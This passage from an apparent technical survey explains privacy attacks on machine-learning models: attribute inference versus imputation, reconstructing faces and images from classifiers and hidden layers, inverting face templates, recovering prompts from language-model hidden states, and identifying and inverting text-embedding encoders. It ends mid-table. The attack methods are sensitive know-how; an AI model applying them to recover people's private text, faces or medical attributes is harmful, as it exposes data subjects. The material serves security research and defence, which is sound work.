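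The opposing view is that an accurate guess can harm people wherever it came from. Han and Wang (2015) argue in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that inferences from other people's records can disclose an individual's private information. For example, an insurer who correctly infers a patient's genotype could misuse it even if the patient never took part in the study.

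Fredrikson and colleagues had a different reply, which accepts the comparison that the critics prefer. Their attack worked better on patients in the training set than on others, so the model also leaked something specific to those patients. An attack's total gain has two parts:

(members − baseline) = (outsiders − baseline) + (members − outsiders),

where "members" and "outsiders" stand for the attack's accuracy on people inside and outside the training set. For VKORC1, about 19 of the 22 points came from the first part and 3 from the second. The objection is therefore mostly right about the warfarin model, but the reply is right that something remains. For the decision trees, the second part was much larger.

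### Attacks against imputation

Jayaraman and Evans tested how much a model adds to what an attacker could infer from other data. They compared attacks on models to imputation, the standard statistical way to fill in missing values from known ones. They trained one network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had, and another on 50,000 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $90,000.

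The attacker had to pick, from 10,000 people in the training set, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic in the hospital data or Asian in the census data. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time for the hospital data and 6% for the census data. For imputation, the attacker trained a separate network on complete records of other people and never used the target model. The black-box attack added the target model's confidence to the imputed guess. The white-box attack added the activity of the ten neurons most correlated with the attribute.

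The table shows the percentage of the 100 picks that were right.

| Attacker's own records | Hospital: imputation | Plus black-box | Plus white-box | Census: imputation | Plus black-box | Plus white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 | 25 | 27 | 85 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 73 |

An attacker with 5,000 records of their own gained almost nothing from the model, but white-box access helped a great deal when they had only 50 or 500. Access to the model in effect provided statistics that the attacker had too little data to estimate. It did the same for an attacker with unrepresentative data. With 5,000 records from the smallest hospitals, imputation was right 44% of the time, while the better of two combined white-box attacks was right 52% of the time.

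The largest gap in the table, 60 points on the census data with 500 records, may make the attack look stronger than it is. On that data, imputation did much worse with 500 records than with 50, which should not happen if the attacker uses the data well. A better-tuned imputation baseline might have narrowed the gap.

Jayaraman and Evans conclude that earlier attribute inference attacks, including the one on warfarin, learned nothing from the model that imputation could not provide. Their own results are slightly less clear-cut, since their best black-box attack was 1 to 5 points more accurate than imputation over all the records on four attributes.

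They also report that being in the training set made no difference to a person's exposure. In their direct comparison on the hospital data, the white-box attack alone was right for 49% of its picks among members and 48% among non-members. But they made this comparison on a network trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, which is designed to keep such gaps small.

In a second experiment, which used ordinary training, the white-box attack identified with high confidence an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation did not. After the researchers removed these patients and retrained the network, about 23 of them were still exposed, along with 11 others who had not been exposed before. Most of the exposure therefore did not depend on the patients' own records. The other 16 may have no longer been exposed because their records were removed, or because retraining changes a network somewhat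 anyway.

The two comparisons can differ widely for the same model. For the differentially private hospital network, the gap between members and outsiders was 1 point, while the gap between the white-box attack and imputation was 22 points for an attacker with 50 records. The first figure matters to a patient deciding whether to contribute data, and the second to a hospital deciding whether to publish the model. Patients can't avoid the 22-point gain by withholding their records, so only the hospital can prevent it, by restricting access or changing what the model reveals.

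### A likeness of a class or a copy of a photograph

With images, the population argument depends on what a class contains. In lecture slides from 2017, Vitaly Shmatikov asked whether privacy is broken when an attacker generates representatives of every class from a differentially private model. A typical image of the handwritten digit 3 shows only what people's 3s have in common, but if the class is one person, a typical image shows that person's face.

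The objection is therefore much weaker for face recognisers. Nobody can work out what a stranger looks like from photographs of other people, and when Zhang and colleagues generated faces without the target model, none matched. If the developers removed all of someone's photographs, the recogniser would have no class for that person. The likeness is personal information by either comparison.

A claim that the attacker recovered a photograph must be tested against an image that someone could produce from the class label alone. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) includes such a test, which used a decoder to try to rebuild particular training images from messages produced by a method for auditing labels. The results looked typical of the class but not like the originals. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy on which higher is better,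 was 12.4 decibels, compared with 12.6 for the average image of the class.

The class average is hard to beat on this measure because it minimises squared pixel error, even when it is too blurry to recognise. A reconstruction could score worse and still reveal something private. But the test shows that these reconstructions were no closer to the originals, pixel by pixel, than a guess from the label.

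For faces, Peng and colleagues measure both attack accuracy and the distance between a reconstruction and the nearest private photographs. They compute this distance between vectors from a face-recognition network, so a small distance indicates a similar face but not necessarily the same photograph.

### Images that fool the judging classifier

The evaluator, the second classifier used to measure attack accuracy, can make the same mistakes as the target model. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives examples of images that look like random noise but that an evaluator classifies with high confidence.

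In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in real attacks. They used Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered "yes" for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones. They then judged 27 attack set-ups both ways, including these five.

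| Attack | Private faces | Generator trained on | Accepted by evaluator | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | Flickr | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Flickr | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | Other CelebA faces | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | Other CelebA faces | 73.1% | 69.5% |

Gemini accepted at most 80% of the images in any set-up. The success rates of over 90% for recent attacks on FaceScrub came from evaluators of this kind, so a person would probably recognise a much smaller share of the faces.

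The paper's false-positive rate, which reaches 99%, is the share of images rejected by Gemini that the evaluator accepted, not the share of apparent successes that were false. The 99% comes from PLG-MI, where Gemini rejected about 26% of all the images and the evaluator accepted nearly all of these, so about a quarter of the apparent successes were false by Gemini's standard. For PPA in the first row, the false-positive rate was lower, at 90%, but about 70% of the apparent successes were false.

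Similar acceptance rates can also hide disagreement about individual images. For Chen and colleagues' attack, the evaluator and Gemini accepted nearly the same share of images but disagreed on 39% of them.

Ho and colleagues attribute the false positives to adversarial patterns, since a pattern that fools one classifier often fools another trained on the same people. As a control, they labeled photographs of strangers with randomly chosen FaceScrub names. The evaluator accepted 0.9% of these, compared with 89% of the PPA reconstructions that had failed the identity check.

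This is good evidence that the reconstructions contain something the evaluator associates with the target, but weaker evidence that the something is an adversarial pattern. A failed reconstruction may have the target's jaw and hairline and still not look like the same person. Random strangers would not share these features, so photographs of lookalikes would have been a better control.

Gemini is also an imperfect judge. The researchers asked four people to assess each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the images that people accepted, but also 23% of those they rejected. Another comparison with human judgement gave false-positive rates of 15% for Gemini and 44% for the evaluator. The evaluator's rate was about half of that found in most of the comparisons with Gemini. Leaving out the images that people disagreed about probably made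 both judges look better.

Evaluators can also miss good likenesses. Smith and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist adversarial changes, then scored the same reconstructions with two evaluators. The standard evaluator recognised 43% of them, while one also trained to resist such changes recognised 90%. The researchers don't treat either result as the truth. They attribute the gap to the standard evaluator relying partly on patterns too faint for people to see, so that it may miss visible features of a face. Attack accuracy can therefore be too high for one target model and too low for another, which makes both the figures and comparisons between models unreliable.

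The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two defences. When Ho and colleagues compared two protected versions of the same network, the evaluator accepted 34% of the reconstructions from the first and 43% from the second, while Gemini accepted 25% and 19%.

Human judges avoid some of these problems. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) attacked models that process both images and text, and had thousands of participants judge the reconstructions for two face datasets and one dog-breed dataset. They accepted 53% to 61% of the reconstructions as showing the same identity as the private images. But a yes/no question has no fixed chance level, because some people will say "yes" to any face of roughly the right age and sex. The 2015 line-up test did have a fixed chance level, because workers chose among six answers.

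## Recovering an input from a network's internal layers

In the attacks on face classifiers, the attacker looked for any image that fit a given name. In input inversion, the attacker has the numbers that a network computed for one particular input, such as a photograph, and tries to recover that input. This attacker has more information to work with, because a hidden layer can contain thousands of numbers, whereas a classifier's output may be a single name.

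The main methods came from researchers who wanted to understand image networks, not attack them.

### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of a photograph each layer keeps. Write Φ(x) for the numbers a layer computes from image x, and Φ₀ for the numbers it computed from the original. They started from random noise and used gradient descent to find

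x* = arg min over x of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R(x) + λ₂V(x).

The first term measures the mismatch, and the other two penalise unnatural images. R adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from the average, so a pixel twice as far from the average adds 64 times as much to R. V adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a V of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 has a V of 3, so minimising V favours smooth areas over speckle.

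They tested a version of AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Its early layers are convolutional, so each number they output depends on a small patch of the image and has a position in a grid that matches the patch's position. Its last three layers are fully connected, so each number they output depends on the whole image.

Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost perfect. They became fuzzier with depth but still looked like the photograph through the last convolutional layer. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained parts similar to those in the original, but arranged differently. For example, the reconstruction of a photograph of a flamingo showed several flamingos of different sizes.

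Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error by comparing the network's representations of the original and reconstructed images, rather than their pixels. By this measure the last layer was the easiest to invert, with an error of 8.5%, although its images looked least like the originals. When they made the smoothness penalty 100 times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the results barely resembled natural images. A close match in a deep layer therefore doesn't show that the attacker has found the right image, and a face classifier's confidence doesn't show it either, for the same reason.

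### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder, a second network that turns representations back into images, much as Yang and colleagues later did for confidence vectors. If φ is the output of one AlexNet layer for photograph x, training the decoder f minimises the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖². The best possible decoder for this objective returns

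f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀],

the average of all the images that could have produced φ₀, weighted by how likely they are.

This average explains why decoders produce blurred images. If a representation fits two photographs equally well, and one pixel is black (0) in the first and white (1) in the second, guessing either colour gives an average squared error of 0.5. Guessing grey gives 0.25, so the decoder returns grey. The reconstruction is therefore blurred where the representation doesn't determine the pixel values and sharp where it does.

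| | Search | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | Gradients | Pairs of images and representations |
| Source of the prior | Hand-written penalties | Learned from the training photographs |
| Time per image | About 6 seconds | About 5 milliseconds, after training |
| Typical result from deep layers | Sharp parts, with colours and positions lost | Right colours and rough positions, but blurred |

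The decoder recovered colours and rough outlines even from AlexNet's final layer, which holds its scores for the 1,000 classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had failed to recover the colours and positions, even though the layer contained that information. A failed attack on a deep layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer is safe.

A decoder can return details that the representation does not contain. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted hand-designed image features computed from greyscale copies of the images, the decoder still often coloured the sky and grass correctly, because it had learned their usual colours. In other pictures it produced the wrong colours.

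Their test with an apple is better evidence of what AlexNet keeps. They changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and then blue, and the decoder could recover the colour from the final layer. A decoder relying only on its prior would not produce a blue apple. The reconstructions depended little on the five highest scores and much more on the small scores of all the other classes, which fits Yang and colleagues' later results on truncated confidence vectors.

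Coarsely rounding a layer's values may do little to prevent reconstruction. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero value in the first two fully connected layers with the same constant, and the reconstructions hardly got worse. In the first of these layers, nearly all the recoverable information was in which units were active, not how strongly.

### Split computing

A phone or camera may be too weak to run a whole network. In split computing, also called collaborative inference, the device runs the first few layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. The photograph never leaves the device, and people have presented this as a privacy benefit.

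He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, tested that claim against a server that follows the protocol but tries to recover the input. They considered three kinds of access:

- **White-box.** The server knows the device's layers, perhaps because the developer downloaded a public model. It searches for an image with the same representation, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did.
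- **Black-box.** The server can submit images to the device's layers and see the output. It trains a decoder on the resulting pairs.
- **Query-free.** The server has only its own layers, f₂, and labelled images like those in the training data. It trains a surrogate g for the device's layers so that f₂(g(x)) gives the right labels, then runs the white-box search on g.

He and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a network with six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The table shows structural similarity, a score that equals 1 when two images are identical. They treated images scoring below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

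| Attacker | Split after layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Black-box, with similar photographs | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Black-box, with random noise as queries | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Query-free, structure of the device's layers known | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Query-free, structure unknown | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Almost any attacker could recover the photograph after one layer, but after four layers the attacker needed either the network's weights or the ability to query it plus suitable photographs. The black-box attacker did only slightly better with the original training photographs than with other photographs of the same kind, scoring 0.694 rather than 0.680 after layer 4.

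He and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device, because it mixes information from the whole image. Their evidence comes from the query-free attack on handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about stronger attackers. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already recovered colours and rough positions through three such layers. The advice is also hard to follow, since developers usually split a network early to reduce the device's computation.

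Results for deep layers have since improved a great deal. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack that needs at most 4,096 pairs of images and representations. One network translates the representation into the latent space of a public image generator, and a second, built from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, corrects the result in a single step. The generator then produces the picture. The attack only has to learn the translation from the pairs, because the generator already contains a strong prior about images.

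They attacked ResNet-50, a deeper classifier than AlexNet, at the end of the first and last of its four main stages and partway through the middle two. In stage order, a ResNet-50 classifier assigned 71%, 71%, 70% and 37% of the reconstructions to the correct class. For images made with Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, the figures were 13% after the first stage and 0% after the last. With only 128 pairs, the new attack scored 28% after the last stage.

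Some of the recovered detail is probably invented, especially after the last stage. At that stage, the second network raised the share of correctly classified images from 4% to 37% without bringing them closer to the originals pixel by pixel (the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 20.4 decibels before and 20.3 after). It may have made a vague dog look convincing without making it look more like the dog in the photograph. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini described the same main object in the original and the reconstruction for 70% of images after the first stage but only 18% after the last.

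### Stored face templates

Many face-recognition systems store an embedding of each user's face, called a template. To check a new photograph, the system computes its template and accepts the user if the new and stored templates are similar enough.

A website can store scrambled passwords because it only needs to know whether two passwords are identical. A face recognition system needs unscrambled templates whenever it compares them, because two photographs of the same person give slightly different templates, and ordinary scrambling would make them completely different. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) wrote in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* that almost all vendors they knew of stored templates without special protection.

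Mai and colleagues assume an attacker who has a stolen face template, knows nothing else about the victim, and has black-box access to the network that made the template, for example by buying the vendor's software. They generated faces with a GAN, computed a template for each, and trained a decoder to reconstruct the faces from the templates. To reduce blurring, they trained their best decoders to match features that another network extracted from the images, rather than individual pixels. They attacked FaceNet, whose templates contain only 128 numbers.

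The system's threshold was set so that it would wrongly accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. On a standard set of photographs, 95% of the reconstructions matched the photograph behind the stolen template, and 58% matched another photograph of the same person. The second figure better measures how much of the person's identity the attacker recovered, because copying the original photograph's pose and lighting can also raise the first.

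An attacker who wants to log in as someone else succeeds if the image fools the network, even if no human would recognise the face. But Mai and colleagues fed their images directly into the network, whereas an attacker at a real camera would have to make a print or mask and get it past any checks for fakes.

Recent attacks also produce faces that other recognition systems accept, which is stronger evidence of a real likeness. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used a public diffusion model that generates a face from one kind of embedding, and trained only a small network to convert the victim's embeddings into that kind. For one common recognition model, four other systems accepted 99%, 94%, 66% and 76% of the generated faces, at thresholds that would wrongly accept 1% of mismatched pairs. Without the conversion, the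 average acceptance rate was 7.5%.

They also attacked four systems designed to protect privacy, and average acceptance was still 68% to 84%. These systems hide the photograph on its way to the recogniser but do not directly protect the embedding it produces.

The conversion depends on having pairs from the victim's network. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, tested four earlier attacks trained on templates from a network called ArcFace. At least 99.9% of the reconstructions from ArcFace templates matched the original photograph, but only about 1% of those from other networks' templates did, which is the rate expected for unrelated faces at the threshold they used. One of the four, *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025), was designed to produce sharper features and faces that fool more systems, but it also failed on templates from other networks.

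Shen and colleagues trained a new attack on templates from five networks, chosen because their training methods arrange templates in different ways. The attack estimates which of the five networks' templates a stolen template most resembles and combines five converters accordingly. On six networks not used in training, 35% to 47% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph, and 19% to 21% matched another photograph of the same person. An attacker who doesn't know which network produced a template therefore succeeds much less often, but still often enough that keeping the network secret gives only partial protection.

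### Hidden states of language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector called a hidden state for every token. In the usual "decoder-only" design, the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens.

With images, many different inputs could share nearly the same deep representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for these language models, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same final state. If r(s) is the model's last-layer state at the last token of prompt s, then with probability 1,

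s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′).

The theorem assumes that the developer draws the initial weights from a continuous random distribution, trains the model by gradient descent for a finite number of steps (with step sizes below 1), and uses smooth functions throughout.

The proof has three steps. First, the distance between r(s) and r(s′) is a smooth function of the weights, and a function of this kind is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set. Second, for any two prompts, some weights give different states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of landing on the thin set, just as a random point on a page has no chance of landing exactly on a given line. Third, a training step can reshape the distribution of possible weights but cannot concentrate it on a thin set.

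The result depends on text being made of separate tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that the parts of these models are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, but the models can still be invertible for real token sequences.

The theorem does not show how far apart the states are, and it assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. There are therefore more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible stored states, so some prompts must share a state. Most prompts of that length would be gibberish. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from 100,000 samples of real text and code, they found no two that shared a state.

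Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. It works as follows:

1. For the first position, try tokens from the vocabulary, compute the state each would produce, and stop when one matches the observed state.
2. Keep that token and do the same for the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

SIPIT needs at most about a million trials to recover a 20-token prompt from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, whereas there are about 10^94 possible prompts. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered every token in tests on two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

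The algorithm can still recover the input from observed states that contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Larger changes can make it fail. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that SIPIT found no matching tokens after the researchers had altered a model's states to steer its behaviour. An attacker who knew what the researchers had added could presumably subtract it before running the algorithm.

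Attackers can also see where a recovery failed without knowing the original text, a test they lack when reconstructing a face. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower search to recover 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. After a wrong token, the mismatch between predicted and observed states rose by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the prompt.

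Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that systems that store or send hidden states should treat them as the user's text. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerned training data, which is a separate issue from the states a model computes from a new prompt.

SIPIT does not work on the text embeddings in a vector database, which usually stores one vector per passage. GPT-2's smallest version computes 768 numbers per token, so a 20-token prompt yields 15,360 numbers, while a pooled embedding of the same width would have only 768. The order of the states matters even more than their number, because the first state depends only on the first token, which lets an attacker confirm one token before moving on to the next.

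Pooling prevents this token-by-token matching. Suppose each state is a single number and the states for a two-token text are 2 and 5. An attacker who sees both states can guess the first token until its state matches 2, then guess the second until its state matches 5. If the attacker sees only the average, 3.5, they can't distinguish this text from one whose states are 3 and 4, and can't check a guess about the first token without also guessing the second. With hundreds of dimensions, the average may still identify the text, but the attacker has to search for the whole passage at once.

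The theorem does not cover averages either. Some embedding models use the last state of a decoder-only model as the embedding, and the text may be recoverable from it in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover the text efficiently from that state alone.

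## What an attacker on an embedding system can have, and the first text attacks

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan showed that a single vector, rather than a hidden state for every token, can be enough for an attacker to recover more than half of the words in a short sentence. They also described what such an attacker would need, starting with the vector.

### The parts of an embedding system

Before anyone searches its documents, an embedding system splits them into passages, uses an encoder to turn each passage into a vector, and stores the vectors in a database. When someone searches, the same encoder turns their query into a vector, and the database finds the passages with the closest vectors.

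*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes two common additions. A reranker is a slower model that reads the query together with each of, say, 50 candidate passages and keeps the best three or five. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then uses the chosen passages to write an answer.

| Part | What it handles | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|
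| Encoder | The text itself | Whoever runs the encoder can read the text |
| Connection to a server | Vectors, if the user's device runs the encoder | The server can try to invert them |
| Vector database | Vectors, and sometimes the passages too | A thief can invert the vectors or read the passages |
| Query log | Past searches, as text or vectors | The same |
| Search results | Passages | Weak access controls can show one customer's passages to another |
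| Language model | The query and the chosen passages | A user can ask it to repeat the passages |

Inversion matters only for some of these leaks. If a database keeps readable passages beside their vectors, a thief can just read the passages. Inversion becomes useful when the owner protects the vectors less than the text, for example by encrypting only the passages, or by deleting old documents but keeping their vectors. Song and Raghunathan considered systems that compute embeddings on a user's phone and share only the vectors with a service provider.

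Searches can be sensitive even when the documents are public. Someone searching medical journals may describe their own illness in the query. Raelijohn and colleagues are particularly concerned about a homework service for high school students, who might mention their name, their age or a relative's medical condition.

### What changed from the attacks on classifiers

Song and Raghunathan's threat model has four elements:

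1. the encoder's training data, which may be sensitive
2. the encoder, to which the attacker has white-box or black-box access
3. the target embeddings, which are vectors of texts that the attacker wants to read
4. auxiliary data, which is either plain text or a small amount of text with labels, such as the author of each sentence

Input inversion uses the last three. The first matters only for membership inference, which Song and Raghunathan tested separately.

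Much of this comes from the attacks on classifiers, including the two kinds of access, the use of public data and the search for an input that gives a known output. The main difference is how the attacker gets that output. An attacker on a face recogniser can choose it from the classifier's fixed list of people. An encoder has no such list, and nobody can write down the vector of a message they have never seen, so the attacker has to obtain the target vector.

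The warfarin attack similarly required the attacker to know the patient's dose. Yang and colleagues' attack on photographs also required the attacker to know the scores, which the photographs' owners had posted online.

Access to an encoder is therefore not enough to read other people's messages. Anyone can buy access to a commercial encoder, but this doesn't give them other customers' vectors. A company that uses embeddings should first establish who could obtain the vectors, including through backups, logs and suppliers.

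An attacker who obtains a vector can aim for more than they could with a classifier. Song and Raghunathan contrast earlier model inversion, which produced a typical member of a class, with recovering the exact input text, although their own attacks recovered only a set of words.

### A ladder of access

Song and Raghunathan considered attackers who had the encoder's weights and attackers who could query it freely. Later attacks assume less access. The table lists five attackers, from most access to least. All five have the target vectors and can collect ordinary text from the internet.

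| Rung | What else the attacker has | Who it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | A copy of the encoder | A thief who steals a database built with an open encoder, then downloads the encoder |
| Unlimited queries | The ability to embed any number of texts | An insider at the company that runs the encoder |
| Limited queries | The ability to embed some texts before the cost or a block stops them | A database thief who is also an ordinary customer of the encoder's API |
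| Leaked pairs only | Some texts with their vectors, but no access to the encoder | A former customer who steals a shared database and recognises the entries for their own documents |
| Vectors alone | Nothing else from the system | A thief who finds an unlabelled backup |

As with classifiers, an attacker can usually do whatever those on lower rungs can. For example, someone who can query the encoder can make their own pairs. But the order of the third and fourth rungs can reverse, since someone with a million leaked pairs may be better off than someone limited to a thousand queries.

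An attacker who has stolen only a database of vectors can also get the encoder's weights, by working out which open encoder produced the vectors and downloading it. The number of dimensions in the vectors is a clue, but many encoders produce vectors with the same number.

Raelijohn and colleagues developed a way to identify the encoder without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends queries to the search system and records which passages come back, ignoring their order. They then run the same queries on their own copy of the documents with each candidate encoder, and compare the two sets of passages using the Jaccard index:

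J = (passages in both sets) / (passages in either set).

Suppose the system returns passages A, B and C. A candidate that also returns A, B and C has J = 1 and stays on the list. One that returns A, B and D has J = 2/4 = 0.5, so the attacker rules it out. They continue until one candidate is left.

Finding an ordinary question that distinguishes between all the candidate encoders can take many attempts, so the researchers tried unusual inputs, such as random strings of letters, instructions like "Short answer only" and questions about the system itself. Some queries still distinguished between encoders when the system used a reranker.

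The method assumes that the documents are public and that the right encoder is among the candidates. If the right encoder is missing, the attacker may rule out every candidate or settle on a wrong one that happens to match. The right encoder could also fail the test if the attacker splits the documents differently than the system does. The attacker still has to obtain the target vectors some other way. But knowing the encoder is useful because five of the six inversion attacks that Raelijohn and colleagues review involve querying it.

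An attacker without the encoder's weights can also use queries to train an approximate copy. Raelijohn and colleagues describe work by Tamber and others, who trained local copies of commercial encoders on the vectors that the APIs returned. The copies kept most of the originals' search quality. An attacker could then compute gradients on the copy, though how much these would help to invert the original's vectors depends on how closely the two encoders agree.

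### The 2020 experiment

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover 100,000 sentences by 800 authors in BookCorpus, a collection of 14,000 books. As auxiliary data, they gave the attacker either 200,000 other sentences from BookCorpus, to represent an attacker who has text much like the target's, or 800,000 sentences from Wikipedia.

They attacked four encoders. They trained two themselves, on 40 million sentences from half of the books, so that neighbouring sentences would have similar vectors. One was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and the other was a small transformer with three layers. The remaining two were BERT and ALBERT, public language models with 12 layers each. For these, the embedding was the average of all the tokens' final hidden states.

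The attacks aimed to recover the words in a sentence but not their order, so "The doctor sued my brother" and "my brother sued the doctor" would count as the same answer. Later attacks also recovered the order.

The researchers measured success by precision, the share of the returned words that were in the sentence, and recall, the share of the sentence's words that the attack returned. The F1 score combines the two:

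F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the sentence is "the nurse called my brother" and the attack returns "the", "nurse", "phoned", "my", "mother" and "today". Three of the six returned words appear in the sentence, so precision is 50%. The attack found three of the sentence's five words, so recall is 60%. The F1 score is about 55%.

### Searching for the words with the encoder's weights

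An attacker can't try every possible sentence, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words gives about 6 × 10^44 sequences of ten words. Attacks on faces avoided such a search by using gradient descent, which changes pixel brightness in small steps. Words don't allow small steps, since there is no way to change "cat" slightly in the direction of "dog".

Song and Raghunathan got around this by letting each position in the sentence hold a blend of words. An encoder starts by looking up a vector v_w for each word w. For position i, the attacker keeps a list of scores zᵢ, one for every word in the vocabulary, and feeds the encoder the blend

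v̂ᵢ = Σ s_w · v_w, where s = softmax(zᵢ / T).

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If φ is the encoder and e the stolen vector, the attacker uses gradient descent to find scores that minimise

‖φ(v̂₁, …, v̂_ℓ) − e‖².

At the end, they take the word with the highest score at each of the ℓ positions.

In a toy example, each text is one word and the encoder returns that word's vector, which is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The stolen vector is (1, 0). An even blend of the two words gives (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from the stolen vector. If the attacker shifts the weights to 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the squared distance falls to 0.18. The attacker keeps shifting weight to "cat" until it has nearly all of it.

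The temperature T controls how evenly the words blend. The researchers set it to 0.05. If the score for "cat" is 0.05 higher than for "dog", the weights are 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 0.05. A low temperature therefore keeps each blend closer to a single word, which is what a real sentence has at each position.

This search reached an F1 score of 56.7% on the LSTM and 35.6% on the small transformer. It almost completely failed on the deeper models, scoring 3.1% on ALBERT and 0.87% on BERT. An attacker who ignored the vector and always answered with a few common words, such as "the" and "I", would probably have scored higher than 0.87%.

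Song and Raghunathan suggest two reasons. When the encoder has many layers, the objective has many more local minima where a search can get stuck. Deep layers also represent meaning more than wording, so the search may find synonyms or related words instead of the originals. The F1 score would count "physician" as a complete miss for "doctor", although an eavesdropper would learn almost as much from it. A low F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a vector is safe.

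### Going through a lower layer

The researchers repaired the attack by translating the stolen vector into an earlier layer of the encoder, where the words are easier to find. The attacker runs the encoder on the auxiliary sentences and records two vectors for each, the final embedding φ(x) and a vector ψ(x) from a lower layer. They then fit a matrix M that predicts the second from the first, by minimising the average of

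‖M φ(x) − ψ(x)‖².

At the very bottom of the encoder, ψ(x) is simply the average of the sentence's word vectors. The attacker therefore looks for a few words whose vectors combine to give the translated vector Me. They choose a weight z_w ≥ 0 for every word in the vocabulary to minimise

‖Σ z_w · v_w − Me‖² + λ Σ z_w,

and keep the words whose weights are at least 0.01.

For example, if "fever" has the vector (4, 0) and "cough" has (0, 2), their average is (2, 1). An attacker who sees (2, 1) can work out that it contains half of each. Real vocabularies have far more words than a vector has numbers, so many combinations would fit. The last term, with λ = 0.1, penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves a short list of words. A weight can't be negative, because a word either contributes to the average or is absent.

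With this repair, the F1 score rose from 0.87% to 49.7% on BERT and from 3.1% to 62.3% on ALBERT. The direct search did much worse on embeddings from deeper layers of these models. The repaired attack also did worse on them, but its performance fell far less.

The direct search on BERT had failed even though the final vector still contained information about the words, and a single matrix could extract it. With AlexNet too, a gradient search had missed colours that a trained decoder later recovered from the last layer.

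### Learning the words from queries

An attacker without the weights can't compute gradients or see the lower layers, so they train an inversion model to predict the set of words in a sentence from its vector. To get training data, they send each auxiliary sentence to the encoder and pair the returned vector with the sentence's words. Yang and colleagues had done much the same with photographs and confidence vectors. The attack takes one query per sentence, or 200,000 to 800,000 in this experiment, so it belongs on the second rung of the ladder unless the attacker has a large query allowance.

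Song and Raghunathan built two versions of the inversion model. The first gives each word in the vocabulary an independent probability of being in the sentence. The second predicts one word at a time from the vector and the words it has already chosen, so after choosing "New" it can raise the probability of "York".

| Encoder | Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
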